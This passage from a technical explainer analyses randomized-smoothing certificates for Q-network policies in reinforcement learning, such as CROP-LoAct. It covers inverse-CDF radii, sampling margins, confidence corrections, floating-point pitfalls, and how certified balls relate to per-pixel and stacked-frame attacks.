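Cohen and colleagues prove the same kind of optimality for classifiers when the two class probabilities add up to at most 1. They need this condition because a classifier returns one class per input, so the regions of two classes can't overlap. Two Q-values can both be high at the same input, and in the example both equal $V_{\max}$ between $x = -0.013$ and $x = 0.052$. The construction for Q-values therefore works for any $p_1$ and $p_2$.

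Real networks are rarely this unfavourable, and more information about the network can give a larger radius. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average does not show how the outputs vary under noise. In their extreme example, a classifier returns a score of 0.55 for every noisy copy of the input. Its smoothed score stays at 0.55 under any perturbation, but a method that uses only the average has to allow for scores that jump between 0 and 1. Their own method estimates how often the score exceeds each of several thresholds and applies the half-space argument to each threshold. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it certified significantly larger radii than using the average alone.

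The gain could be large for a Q-network too. Suppose the normalised output for left is 0.6 on half of the noise draws and 0.8 on the other half, while the output for right is split equally between 0.45 and 0.65. The averages are still 0.70 and 0.55, but the smoothed value can't fall below 0.6 for left or rise above 0.65 for right. With $\sigma = 0.1$, Kumar and colleagues' bounds cross at a distance of 0.115, nearly six times the radius computed from the averages. The sampled policy in *CROP* already computes thousands of outputs per action at every step, so using their distribution would need no further passes through the network.

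Kumar and colleagues also certify the margin, the top score minus the next one at the same noisy input. A proven limit on the difference between two actions' Q-values would enlarge this radius, as it does the linear one. If the difference were at most 3 points in either direction, an average difference of 1.5 would give a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or 0.067 for $\sigma = 0.1$.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) notes that a known Lipschitz constant for the network also tightens the bound, because it rules out the worst-case step function.

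### How much larger it is than the linear radius

The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$. The normal density never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this derivative is never below $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.507$. Therefore

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{2\pi}\,(p_1 - p_2) \approx 1.25\,\sigma\,\frac{G}{W},$$

and the right-hand side is the linear radius from the halved constant. The inverse CDF never gives less, and how much more it gives depends on where the two values lie. All four pairs below have a gap of 0.15, with $\sigma = 0.1$.

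| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Linear radius | Inverse CDF radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.0188 | 0.0189 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0188 | 0.0199 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0188 | 0.0402 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.0188 | 0.0666 |

The normal curve is symmetric, so a pair near the bottom of the range, such as 0.16 and 0.01, also has a radius of 0.0666. The difference between the inverse-CDF radius and the linear bound grows when the two values lie at opposite ends of the range. With $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the inverse CDF gives a certified radius of $2.33\,\sigma$, while the linear bound gives $1.23\,\sigma$.

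Because of this advantage, assuming too wide a value range reduces the inverse CDF radius more than the linear radius. Suppose the network's outputs lie between 0 and 10, with smoothed values of 9.9 and 0.1. If the calculation assumes a range from $-5$ to 15 instead, the normalised values become 0.745 and 0.255. The linear radius halves, but the inverse CDF radius drops from $2.33\,\sigma$ to $0.66\,\sigma$, because neither value is now close to an end of the assumed range.

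Delattre and colleagues derive how much tighter the lemma becomes for a classifier whose scores can't reach the top of the assumed range. If the highest possible score is 0.8 and the smoothed score is 0.7, their formula lowers the limit on the slope of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from 1 to about 0.47 at that input.

### Class probabilities and Q-values

Cohen and colleagues proved a version of the formula for classifiers, in which $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise. Their proof is modelled on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful way to tell two probability distributions apart. This version also follows from the 1-Lipschitz lemma when $h$ is 1 if the classifier returns a given class and 0 otherwise, because the average of $h$ is then that class's probability.

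The classifier version works directly for a Q-network if each noise draw counts as a vote for the action with the highest Q-value. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) smooths its agents this way and computes the radius from vote shares instead of normalised Q-values. Each vote is either 0 or 1, so there is no need to work out the Q-network's range.

Voting can certify a much larger radius than averaging when one action's lead is small but consistent. In the toy CartPole network, left minus right equals $3s_3 + 4s_4$, the gap is 0.10, and the true tolerance is 0.02. Suppose the outputs level off far from the observation, so that they span 10 points in total, but left still scores higher on the same inputs as before. With $\sigma = 0.1$, noise changes the difference by a normal amount with standard deviation 0.5. Left wins with probability $\Phi(0.2) = 0.579$, so the voting radius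 is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, which equals the true tolerance. Averaging uses the gap as a fraction of the range, which is 1% here, and certifies only about 0.00125 for values near the middle.

But voting ignores how strong each preference is. If left is better by 0.1 points on 60% of the draws and worse by 5 points on the rest, the voting agent goes left and the averaging agent goes right. Each radius certifies a different decision, so the larger one isn't necessarily the better guarantee.

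A common shortcut for classifiers is also invalid for averaged Q-values. Class probabilities add up to 1, so the runner-up has at most $1 - p_1$, and substituting this bound gives the simpler radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. Averaged Q-values have no fixed sum, so the bound doesn't apply to them. With 0.70 and 0.55, the shortcut would give 0.052 instead of 0.0199. Even for classifiers, the shortcut certifies nothing when $p_1$ is below one half, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that the two-value formula can still certify a radius there. For example, values of 0.4 and 0.2 give $0.29\,\sigma$.

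### The choice of sigma

As with the linear radius, a larger $\sigma$ increases the factor in front of the formula but usually shrinks the action gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the best $\sigma$ depends on the environment and the training algorithm.

The one-input network outputs 1 for left within 0.1 of the observation and 0 elsewhere, and it always outputs 0.3 for right. It is simple enough to compare each certificate with the actual distance at which the smoothed policy switches to right, shown in the last column.

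| $\sigma$ | Linear radius | Inverse CDF radius | Actual tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.126 |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.151 |
| 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.146 |

As $\sigma$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the factor in front of the formula quadruples, but the difference between the two inverse CDF values shrinks from 2.21 to 0.23. The linear radius is largest at $\sigma = 0.10$, while the inverse CDF radius is largest at $\sigma = 0.05$. At that noise level, the value of left is 0.95, which increases the inverse CDF radius because it is near the top of the range.

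Reducing the noise further, to 0.02, barely reduces the inverse CDF radius, because $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ grows nearly as fast as $\sigma$ shrinks. But the value of the left action is then 0.9999994, which is too close to 1 for an agent to confirm if it has to estimate the value from noise samples.

As $\sigma$ increases from 0.05 to 0.10, the certified radius falls but the actual tolerance rises. The certificate allows for the Q-value of the action "right" to increase as the observation moves, although in this network that value never changes. The $\sigma$ with the largest certified radius therefore may not give the agent that is hardest to attack.

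Cohen and colleagues measured how a larger $\sigma$ affects accuracy on ImageNet. Of the noise levels they tried, $\sigma = 0.25$ certified the most images at a radius of 0.5, and the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, $\sigma = 1.00$ certified the most, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were both correctly labelled and certified to that radius.

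They also found that high-resolution images tolerate more noise per pixel, because the content that distinguishes one class from another remains visible at higher noise levels. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a network can average away some of the noise. The four numbers in a CartPole observation are much less redundant, which leaves less room to raise $\sigma$ before the agent can't tell where the rod is.

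## How much does sampling weaken the guarantee?

The formula for the certified radius needs exact smoothed Q-values, but an agent can only estimate them from a finite number of noise draws. Wu and colleagues allow for the estimation error by lowering the estimate for the best action and raising the estimate for the runner-up before they compute the radius. The resulting radius is smaller and is valid only with a stated probability.

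### From noise draws to a radius

Their procedure, CROP-LoAct, runs at every time step:

1. Draw $m$ Gaussian noise vectors and add each one to the observation.
2. Pass the $m$ noisy observations through the Q-network and clip every output to the value range, which the developer has estimated beforehand.
3. For each action $a$, average the $m$ clipped outputs to get $\hat Q(s,a)$.
4. Rank the actions by their averages and take the best one, $a_1$. Call the runner-up $a_2$.
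5. Compute the margin $\tau = W\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2m)}$.
6. If $\hat Q(s,a_1) \ge \hat Q(s,a_2) + 2\tau$, report the radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\hat Q(s,a_1)-\tau-V_{\min}}{W}\Big) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\hat Q(s,a_2)+\tau-V_{\min}}{W}\Big)\right).$$

Otherwise, report that certification failed and leave the radius undefined.

The margin $\tau$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent values all lie in an interval of width $W$, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2mt^2/W^2)$. The same bound holds for falling below the mean by $t$ or more. Setting the bound equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives $\tau$. CROP-LoAct clips the outputs because the inequality requires values in a known interval.

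With Wu and colleagues' settings, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 1.22% of $W$, so an action gap below 2.45% of $W$ gets no certificate. The margin also caps the radius, which could grow without limit if the values were exact. Even if the best action returns $V_{\max}$ on every draw and the runner-up returns $V_{\min}$ on every draw, the normalised values that enter the formula are 0.988 and 0.012, so the radius can't exceed $2.25\,\sigma$.

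The next table shows how much the margin weakens the guarantee for four pairs of values with the same gap, at $\sigma = 0.1$. It assumes that the averages equal the exact smoothed values.

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Radius from exact values | Radius from 10,000 draws | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.0189 | 0.0158 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0199 | 0.0166 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0402 | 0.0325 | 19% |
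| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.0666 | 0.0482 | 28% |

Sampling weakens the guarantee most near the end of the range. The inverse CDF is steep there, so an error of one percentage point in the value changes the radius more than it would elsewhere.

For the same reason, sampling reduces the radius more when $\sigma$ is small. For the one-input network used earlier to compare noise levels, exact values give almost the same radius at $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, 0.054 and 0.055. With 10,000 draws, the radii fall to 0.027 and 0.052. At $\sigma = 0.02$, nearly all of the exact radius depends on knowing that the value of left is 0.9999994, but the samples can only prove that it is at least 0.988.

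### Votes allow a sharper bound

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of outputs within the range, including the most spread-out one, where half the outputs equal $V_{\min}$ and half $V_{\max}$. Under action voting, each draw counts as 0 or 1, so the number of votes for an action follows a binomial distribution. An exact lower bound on the action's true vote share is then the smallest share that would produce at least the observed number of votes with probability at least $\alpha$.

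If all 10,000 draws give the same action, the 95% lower confidence bound on that action's vote share solves $p^{10{,}000} = 0.05$, which gives $p = 0.9997$. Vote shares add up to 1, so every other action has at most 0.0003, and the certified radius is $3.43\,\sigma$. With Hoeffding's inequality, proving the same bound would take about 17 million draws.

Sun and colleagues smooth by voting, but they estimate the vote shares with Hoeffding's margin, as for averaged Q-values, and use only 100 draws. The margin is then 0.122, so no radius can exceed $1.16\,\sigma$, however consistent the votes are. The exact binomial bound would allow up to $1.89\,\sigma$ from the same draws. For one of their agents in the Atari game RoadRunner, with $\sigma = 0.05$, they report a radius of 0.0576, when the highest value their method can return is 0.0582. The number of draws and the choice of bound limit this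 radius, so it is a poor measure of how much perturbation the agent could withstand.

An empirical Bernstein inequality could also give averaged Q-values a smaller margin, because it uses the measured spread of the outputs instead of assuming the worst case. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 5% of $W$ under noise, a standard version gives a margin of about 0.22% of $W$ for $m = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, less than a fifth of Hoeffding's. The agent already has the individual outputs, so this would not require more passes through the network.

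### The price of more draws

The Hoeffding margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Wu and colleagues report that 10,000 passes through the network took between 2 and 9 seconds on consumer graphics cards, depending on how busy the server was. A run of ten episodes with 500 steps each took between 2.5 and 12.5 hours. The times below for other values of $m$ assume that running time is proportional to the number of draws.

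| Draws $m$ | Margin (% of $W$) | Highest radius, Hoeffding | Highest radius, exact binomial | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | $1.16\,\sigma$ | $1.89\,\sigma$ | 0.02–0.09 s |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | $1.77\,\sigma$ | $2.75\,\sigma$ | 0.2–0.9 s |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | $2.25\,\sigma$ | $3.43\,\sigma$ | 2–9 s |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | $2.66\,\sigma$ | $4.01\,\sigma$ | 20–90 s |

Sun and colleagues call 10,000 draws impractical, and they are right for an agent that must react within a fraction of a second. But 100 draws are often too few to certify averaged Q-values. In one of their examples, the two best actions have averages of 3 and $-3$, the Q-value range is $-10$ to 10, and $\sigma = 0.1$. The certified radius is 0.007 with 100 draws, but it would be 0.035 with 10,000 draws and 0.039 with exact values.

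A developer could run the agent with few draws and later certify the same observations with many. The certificates would still apply to the exact smoothed policy, but the agent would act on much rougher averages and choose a different action from that policy more often.

### Which statement holds with 95% confidence?

Wu and colleagues describe $\alpha = 0.05$ as a one-sided confidence parameter, so it applies to each bound separately. The radius uses two bounds, and if each may fail with probability 5%, both hold with probability at least 90%, not 95%.

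CROP-LoAct also uses the same draws to choose the best action and to bound its value, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to an action fixed before the draws. If two actions have the same smoothed Q-value, the one chosen is more likely to have an average that is too high, so its lower bound fails more often than the inequality would imply.

Sampling may also misidentify the runner-up, because the action that ranks third in the sample might have a higher true value than the one that ranks second. A bound that holds with 95% probability for a single action doesn't rule this out. The theorem needs an upper limit on the smoothed value of every action except the top one, as Cohen and colleagues state explicitly for classes.

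A union bound fixes all three problems. With $K$ actions, there are $2K$ possible errors, because each average can be too high or too low by more than the margin. If each error has a probability of at most $\alpha/(2K)$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ none of them occurs. In that case the lower bound is valid for whichever action leads, and $\hat Q(s,a_2) + \tau$ is a valid upper limit for every other action, since no other action has a higher average than $a_2$. The corrected margin is

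$$\tau = W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 draws, the bound on the sampling error is 1.48% of $W$ for the two actions in CartPole. For the five actions in Highway, a driving simulator that Wu and colleagues also use, the bound is 1.63% of $W$, and the largest possible radius falls from $2.25\,\sigma$ to $2.14\,\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the selection problem by picking the class with one small set of noise draws and bounding its probability with a separate, larger set. The choice doesn't depend on the draws that enter the bound, so the usual confidence level applies. They also don't have to identify the runner-up, because class probabilities add to 1. A Q-learning agent could use separate draws too, but for averaged Q-values it would still need an upper bound for each of the other actions.

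*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) smooths by voting and uses confidence intervals that cover the vote shares of all actions simultaneously. These intervals rely on a chi-square approximation, so they address the runner-up problem only approximately.

The flaw in CROP-LoAct's confidence statement probably has little effect on its numbers, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Values in an interval of width $W$ have a standard deviation of at most $W/2$, so the average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of at most 0.5% of $W$. The margin of 1.22% of $W$ is therefore at least about 2.45 standard deviations, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 0.7% of the time. For CartPole, the probabilities of the four possible errors add up to less than 3%, so the claimed 95% confidence holds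 under this normal approximation, though it does not follow from the inequality that Wu and colleagues cite.

### Acting without a certificate

CROP-LoAct never abstains. When it can't certify a step, it acts as usual and marks the step as uncertified. Mu and colleagues do the same but record a radius of 0. A self-driving car could instead brake whenever certification fails, but then an attacker could make it brake by pushing the observation towards a tie between actions.

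Even at a certified step, the sampled policy can switch actions if a perturbation just shorter than the radius brings the two best smoothed values close to a tie. A stricter certificate can also cover the sampled policy. On any draw, the difference between two actions' outputs lies between $-W$ and $W$. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that 10,000 draws rank two actions correctly with at least 95% probability if their smoothed values differ by at least 2.45% of $W$. The stricter certificate therefore covers only perturbations that leave a gap at least that large.

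For a task with two actions, averages of 0.70 and 0.55 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radii are:

- 0.0199 if the averages are exact,
- 0.0166 for the smoothed policy after subtracting and adding the margin,
- 0.0134 if the sampled policy also has to choose the same action with 95% probability.

The last figure allows for both estimates being off by the full margin in the unfavourable direction. If they were accurate, a perturbation of length 0.0166 still leaves a gap of 2.5% of $W$, so the margin for estimation error also makes the sampled policy's errors rare, even at that length.

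This protection requires that the attacker can't predict the noise, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a perturbation chosen before the noise is drawn. If the developer reuses the same 10,000 noise vectors at every step, or the attacker can reproduce the random number generator's output, the attacker can search for a perturbation that makes the estimate from those particular draws misleading. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker may know the whole procedure except a secret key, and here the noise must serve as that key.

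### Hundreds of certificates in one episode

A 95% confidence level per certificate is weak if a claim depends on hundreds of certificates. Wu and colleagues address this for their tree search, which explores the states an attacker could lead the agent into. Because the noise is independent at each step, they put the probability that all the certificates hold at $(1-\alpha)^N$, where $N$ is the largest number of attacked states the search explores.

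For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 500$, the confidence is $0.95^{500}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-12}$, which makes the guarantee worthless. Even with only 10 attacked states, the confidence is about 60%. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker can usually perturb only a few steps, so $N$ stays small. That is hard to reconcile with their own threat model, in which the attacker perturbs every observation.

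The margin grows slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks, because it depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm. Dividing $\alpha$ by 500, to 0.0001 per step, makes all 500 bounds of a given kind hold together with 95% probability and raises the margin from 1.22% to 2.15% of $W$. The highest possible radius drops from $2.25\,\sigma$ to $2.02\,\sigma$ for averages, and from $3.43\,\sigma$ to $3.11\,\sigma$ for votes with the exact binomial bound. With five actions, also correcting for all ten possible errors at each step raises the margin to 2.40%. The full correction requires no additional draws, but gaps between 2.45% and 4.8% of the range lose their certificates.

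Mu and colleagues face the same problem with a team of agents. Each agent has its own observation and its own radius, and the team's radius at each step is the smallest of these. If each certificate fails with probability $\alpha$, at least one of $N$ fails with probability up to $N\alpha$, and an episode of $T$ steps involves $N \times T$ tests. They mention dividing $\alpha$ by the number of agents but consider this too conservative because it rejects many valid certificates.

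They instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the tests that pass. For each agent, they test whether its most frequent action has a true vote share of at least one half. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as many votes as were observed if the true share were only one half. They multiply each p-value by a factor that measures how much the agent's action matters for the team's reward, then sort the $H$ resulting values from smallest to largest. They find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/H$ and count the first $k$ tests as passed.

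Limiting the expected share of false certificates allows more certificates than limiting the chance of any false certificate, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Four agents over 500 steps require 2,000 tests. If all of them pass, a 5% limit on the expected share still permits 100 false certificates on average. A claim about the least robust agent or a whole episode can fail because of a single false certificate, so it needs the stricter limit on the chance of any.

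The guarantee has two more weaknesses. The test shows only that an agent has some positive radius, and the length of that radius comes from separate confidence bounds. The team's radius is also the minimum over only the agents that passed, so it doesn't cover the others. Mu and colleagues argue that leaving them out is acceptable because a change in one agent's action doesn't always reduce the team's reward. That may be true, but the team's joint action can still change within the reported radius.

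### Rounding errors

All these bounds assume that the noise is a continuous Gaussian variable and is added exactly. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding can invalidate a certificate even if every statistical bound holds.

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the sums that added noise can produce depend on the starting value. Suppose a computer stores three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.0365 to an input of 0.0500 gives 0.0865. No noise value gives 0.0865 from an input of 1.00, because that would take $-0.9135$, and the nearest numbers the computer can store are $-0.913$ and $-0.914$. A network that reacts to the last digit could use this to distinguish which observation the noise was added to. The proof of the radius assumes that this is impossible wherever the two noise distributions overlap.

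*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploits such effects to build a simple classifier for which smoothing produces wrong certificates, and proposes a version of smoothing whose certificates remain valid in floating-point arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses rounding errors to attack several kinds of certified classifiers, including smoothed ones. Its remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true result. It demonstrates this remedy for linear models and exact certification methods but not for smoothing.

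*Getting a-Round Guarantees* also leaves open how the success of its attacks on smoothed classifiers relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows. If an attack succeeds against a certificate with $\alpha = 0.05$, the cause could be rounding or an incorrect sampled bound.

The same weakness applies to Q-networks, since the proof of their radius relies on the same assumption about the noise. A network trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its input. The risk is greater when someone certifies a network from a source they don't trust, because its maker could have built in that dependence deliberately. More draws or a smaller $\alpha$ would not help in that case, because both address only sampling error.

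## Which perturbations does the certificate cover?

The certificate covers attacks that stay inside the certified ball, the set of inputs within the certified radius. Whether an attack stays inside depends on how widely it spreads the change and on how the agent builds the network's input from its observations.

### A small change to every pixel

Attacks on image-based agents often limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. If each of $d$ input numbers may change by at most $e$, the length of the change is at most $e\sqrt{d}$, reached when every number changes by $e$. For a limit of one brightness level out of 255 on a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size for Atari agents, this maximum is $\sqrt{7056}/255 \approx 0.33$. With 10,000 draws, CROP-LoAct never certifies a radius above $2.25\,\sigma$, so the last column of the table gives the smallest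 $\sigma$ at which it could certify such a change.

| Input | Numbers | Length of a one-level change everywhere | Smallest $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greyscale frame, 84 by 84 | 7,056 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Four such frames | 28,224 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| One colour image, 210 by 160 | 100,800 | 1.25 | 0.55 |

For Pong, Wu and colleagues find that a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suits almost all the training methods they compare. At $\sigma = 0.03$, no certified radius can exceed 0.067, which covers a change of 17 intensity levels in a single pixel but only a fifth of a level in every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame. Two of the methods, SA-MDP and RadialRL, train a network to withstand changes of up to one level (1/255) in every pixel, so a certificate at these values of $\sigma$ can't confirm that robustness, even if the network has it.

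A very small radius may cover no perturbations if the attacker has to deliver an image with whole brightness levels. The smallest possible change is then one level in one pixel, which has a length of 0.0039 after rescaling. The lowest noise level Wu and colleagues list for Atari games is $\sigma = 0.001$, where the radius can't exceed 0.0023. A certificate at that level would be useful only against an attacker who can alter the rescaled numbers directly.

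The conversion also depends on where the developer adds the noise. Wu and colleagues describe an Atari state as a single colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, but they ran four of their networks as other groups had released them, and the released code determines what array each network receives. If the agent first turns the image grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 by averaging neighbouring values, changing every raw value by one level changes each processed pixel by at most one level, because averaging can't enlarge the biggest change. A radius of 0.33 around the processed frame is then enough to cover this perturbation, whereas noise added to the raw image would require a radius of 1.25.

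### Could another kind of noise do better?

The $\ell_p$ norm measures a perturbation $\delta$ as $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. It is the Euclidean length when $p = 2$, and it approaches the size of the largest single change, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as $p$ grows. Wu and colleagues say that their methods generalise to other $\ell_p$ norms. For $p$ above 2, smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a radius equal to the Euclidean radius divided by $d^{1/2-1/p}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel, the divisor is $\sqrt{d}$.

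*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that using other noise does not prevent this shrinkage. If a network's output depends only on the sum of all $d$ pixels, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who adds $e$ to every pixel moves the sum by $ed$, so an $e$ of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to change the decision. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal.

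For $p_1 \ge 1/2$ and $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, they prove that no independent noise of this kind can certify a per-pixel change larger than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

With $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, this limit is $7.1\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise already achieves $2.3\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, so replacing it could gain at most a factor of about three. Uniform noise on each pixel is far worse than Gaussian noise. It can't certify more than $2\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/d$, so covering one level on an 84 by 84 frame would take a $\sigma$ of about 8, although pixels only range from 0 to 1. These limits also apply to Q-networks, since a Q-network can act as a classifier by returning $V_{\max}$ for one action and $V_{\min}$ for the others.

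In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which noise suits which norm. The best noise against an attacker with a limited sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$) has a density whose contours are cubes. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 49% of images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1, compared with 40% for an earlier method using Laplace noise. None of their alternatives beat Gaussian noise against attackers with a limited Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), and noise with spherical contours did best against attackers with a limit on the change to each pixel ($\ell_\infty$).

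They also prove a limit that holds even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. Arbitrarily wide noise makes any classifier constant and therefore perfectly robust, so the theorem needs a condition on accuracy. They require that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still distinguish them after smoothing. Under that condition, a method that uses only the vote shares can't certify a per-pixel change of larger order than $1/\sqrt{d}$. The limit doesn't apply to methods that use more information about the network. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that uses many statistics of the outputs and certifies larger radii, but takes about 100 times as long to run.

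Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, to protect every base classifier against a change of $e$ per pixel, the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d\,e^2$ on 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the noise overwhelms the image when the dimension $d$ is high enough.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for images with redundant pixels, which Cohen and colleagues found tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image by a factor of $k$ in each direction raises the required standard deviation by $k$, but averaging each block of $k \times k$ copies reduces the noise by the same factor. The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem is similarly strict, because two inputs at distance 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm may differ in only one pixel. A smoothed classifier of photographs rarely needs to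 distinguish such inputs, though an agent in a game with a small, fast ball may well need to.

For a fixed $\sigma$, the Euclidean radius itself does not shrink with dimension. *CROP*'s formula for the radius contains no $d$. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound with a factor of $5/\sqrt{d}$, but this multiplies a typical length of the noise vector, which grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise. The factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel, so the bound is about $5\,\sigma$ in any dimension. The radius falls with $d$ only if the developer holds the total length of the noise fixed and so adds less noise to each pixel.

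### Inputs with different units

A Euclidean ball gives every input number the same weight. That is reasonable for pixels, but CartPole's four numbers are a position, a speed, an angle and a rate of rotation, and Wu and colleagues leave them unscaled. In Highway, the input is a table listing two coordinates, two velocities and a constant indicator for each of five vehicles. A change of 0.1 in the indicator counts as much toward the radius as the same change in a car's position.

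Noise with a separate standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each number gives an ellipsoid instead. Dividing every number by its own $\sigma_i$ reduces the problem to the ordinary one, and the action is safe as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2} < \tfrac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

A developer who trusts the position sensor more than the angle sensor can then add more noise to the angle to give it more protection. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists this kind of asymmetric smoothing among several attempts to certify regions other than balls.

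*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional space that keeps only the statistically important features of the data. If an orthogonal projection discards a direction before the input reaches the network, no change along that direction can affect the action, so the certified region is unbounded in that direction. Because the agent cannot use the discarded features, the developer must be sure that it never needs them.

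### The agent sees only the altered input

Under attack, the agent receives $x = s + \delta$ instead of the clean observation $s$. It can only compute a radius around $x$, but the developer wants to know whether the agent would have taken the same action at $s$.

Distance is symmetric, so if $\|\delta\|_2 < r(x)$, the true state $s$ lies inside the certified ball around the observed state $x$. The smoothed policy takes the same action everywhere in that ball, including at $s$. An agent facing an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore check whether $r(x) > \varepsilon$ while it runs, without access to clean data.

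The attacker does influence the radius. On the distance scale, each action's value changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so while the perturbation is shorter than $r(s)$,

$$r(s) - \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; r(s) + \|\delta\|_2.$$

With a clean radius of 0.05 and a perturbation of length 0.03, the agent may find a radius anywhere between 0.02 and 0.08. If it assumes a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.03$, it may fail to confirm an action that was safe. It is certain to confirm the action only where the clean radius exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Radii reported for clean episodes, such as those in *CROP*, therefore overstate how many steps an agent under attack could certify for itself.

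A large radius isn't evidence that nobody has tampered with the observation. A perturbation of length 0.12 could change an observation with radius 0.05 into one with radius 0.06 and a different action. The certificate around the second observation would be correct, but it wouldn't cover the first.

### Stacked frames

A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so many Atari agents feed the network the last four frames together. The proof of the radius doesn't care where the input numbers come from and holds for the whole stack. But an attacker who alters each frame as it arrives now has more to work with. If $\delta_t$ is the change to the frame at time $t$, and each change has length at most $\varepsilon$, the change to the stack has length

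$$\sqrt{\|\delta_t\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t-1}\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t-2}\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t-3}\|_2^2} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

A stack radius of 0.05 therefore covers a budget of only 0.025 per frame.

An altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions. Suppose the attacker changes one frame by 0.04 and then stops, and the radii at the four decisions that use it are 0.05, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.07. The third decision has no guarantee because its radius is less than 0.04, even though the attacker did nothing at that step.

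Wu and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker a fresh budget per step. This fits an attacker who can alter the whole stack of frames, including old ones, at every step before the network receives it. If the attacker can only perturb frames at the camera, the developer has to convert the budget as above.

If an agent adds noise to each frame only once and reuses the noisy copies to save computation, three quarters of the noise in its next stacked input will be old, and the attacker could have learned something about that noise from the agent's previous actions. Drawing new noise for the entire stack at every step avoids this.

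### Noise after the attack

CROP-LoAct adds its noise after the attack, so the attacker must choose one perturbation for all the noisy copies. If the noise came first, the attacker could see each noisy copy and perturb it separately, and the certificate would not hold.

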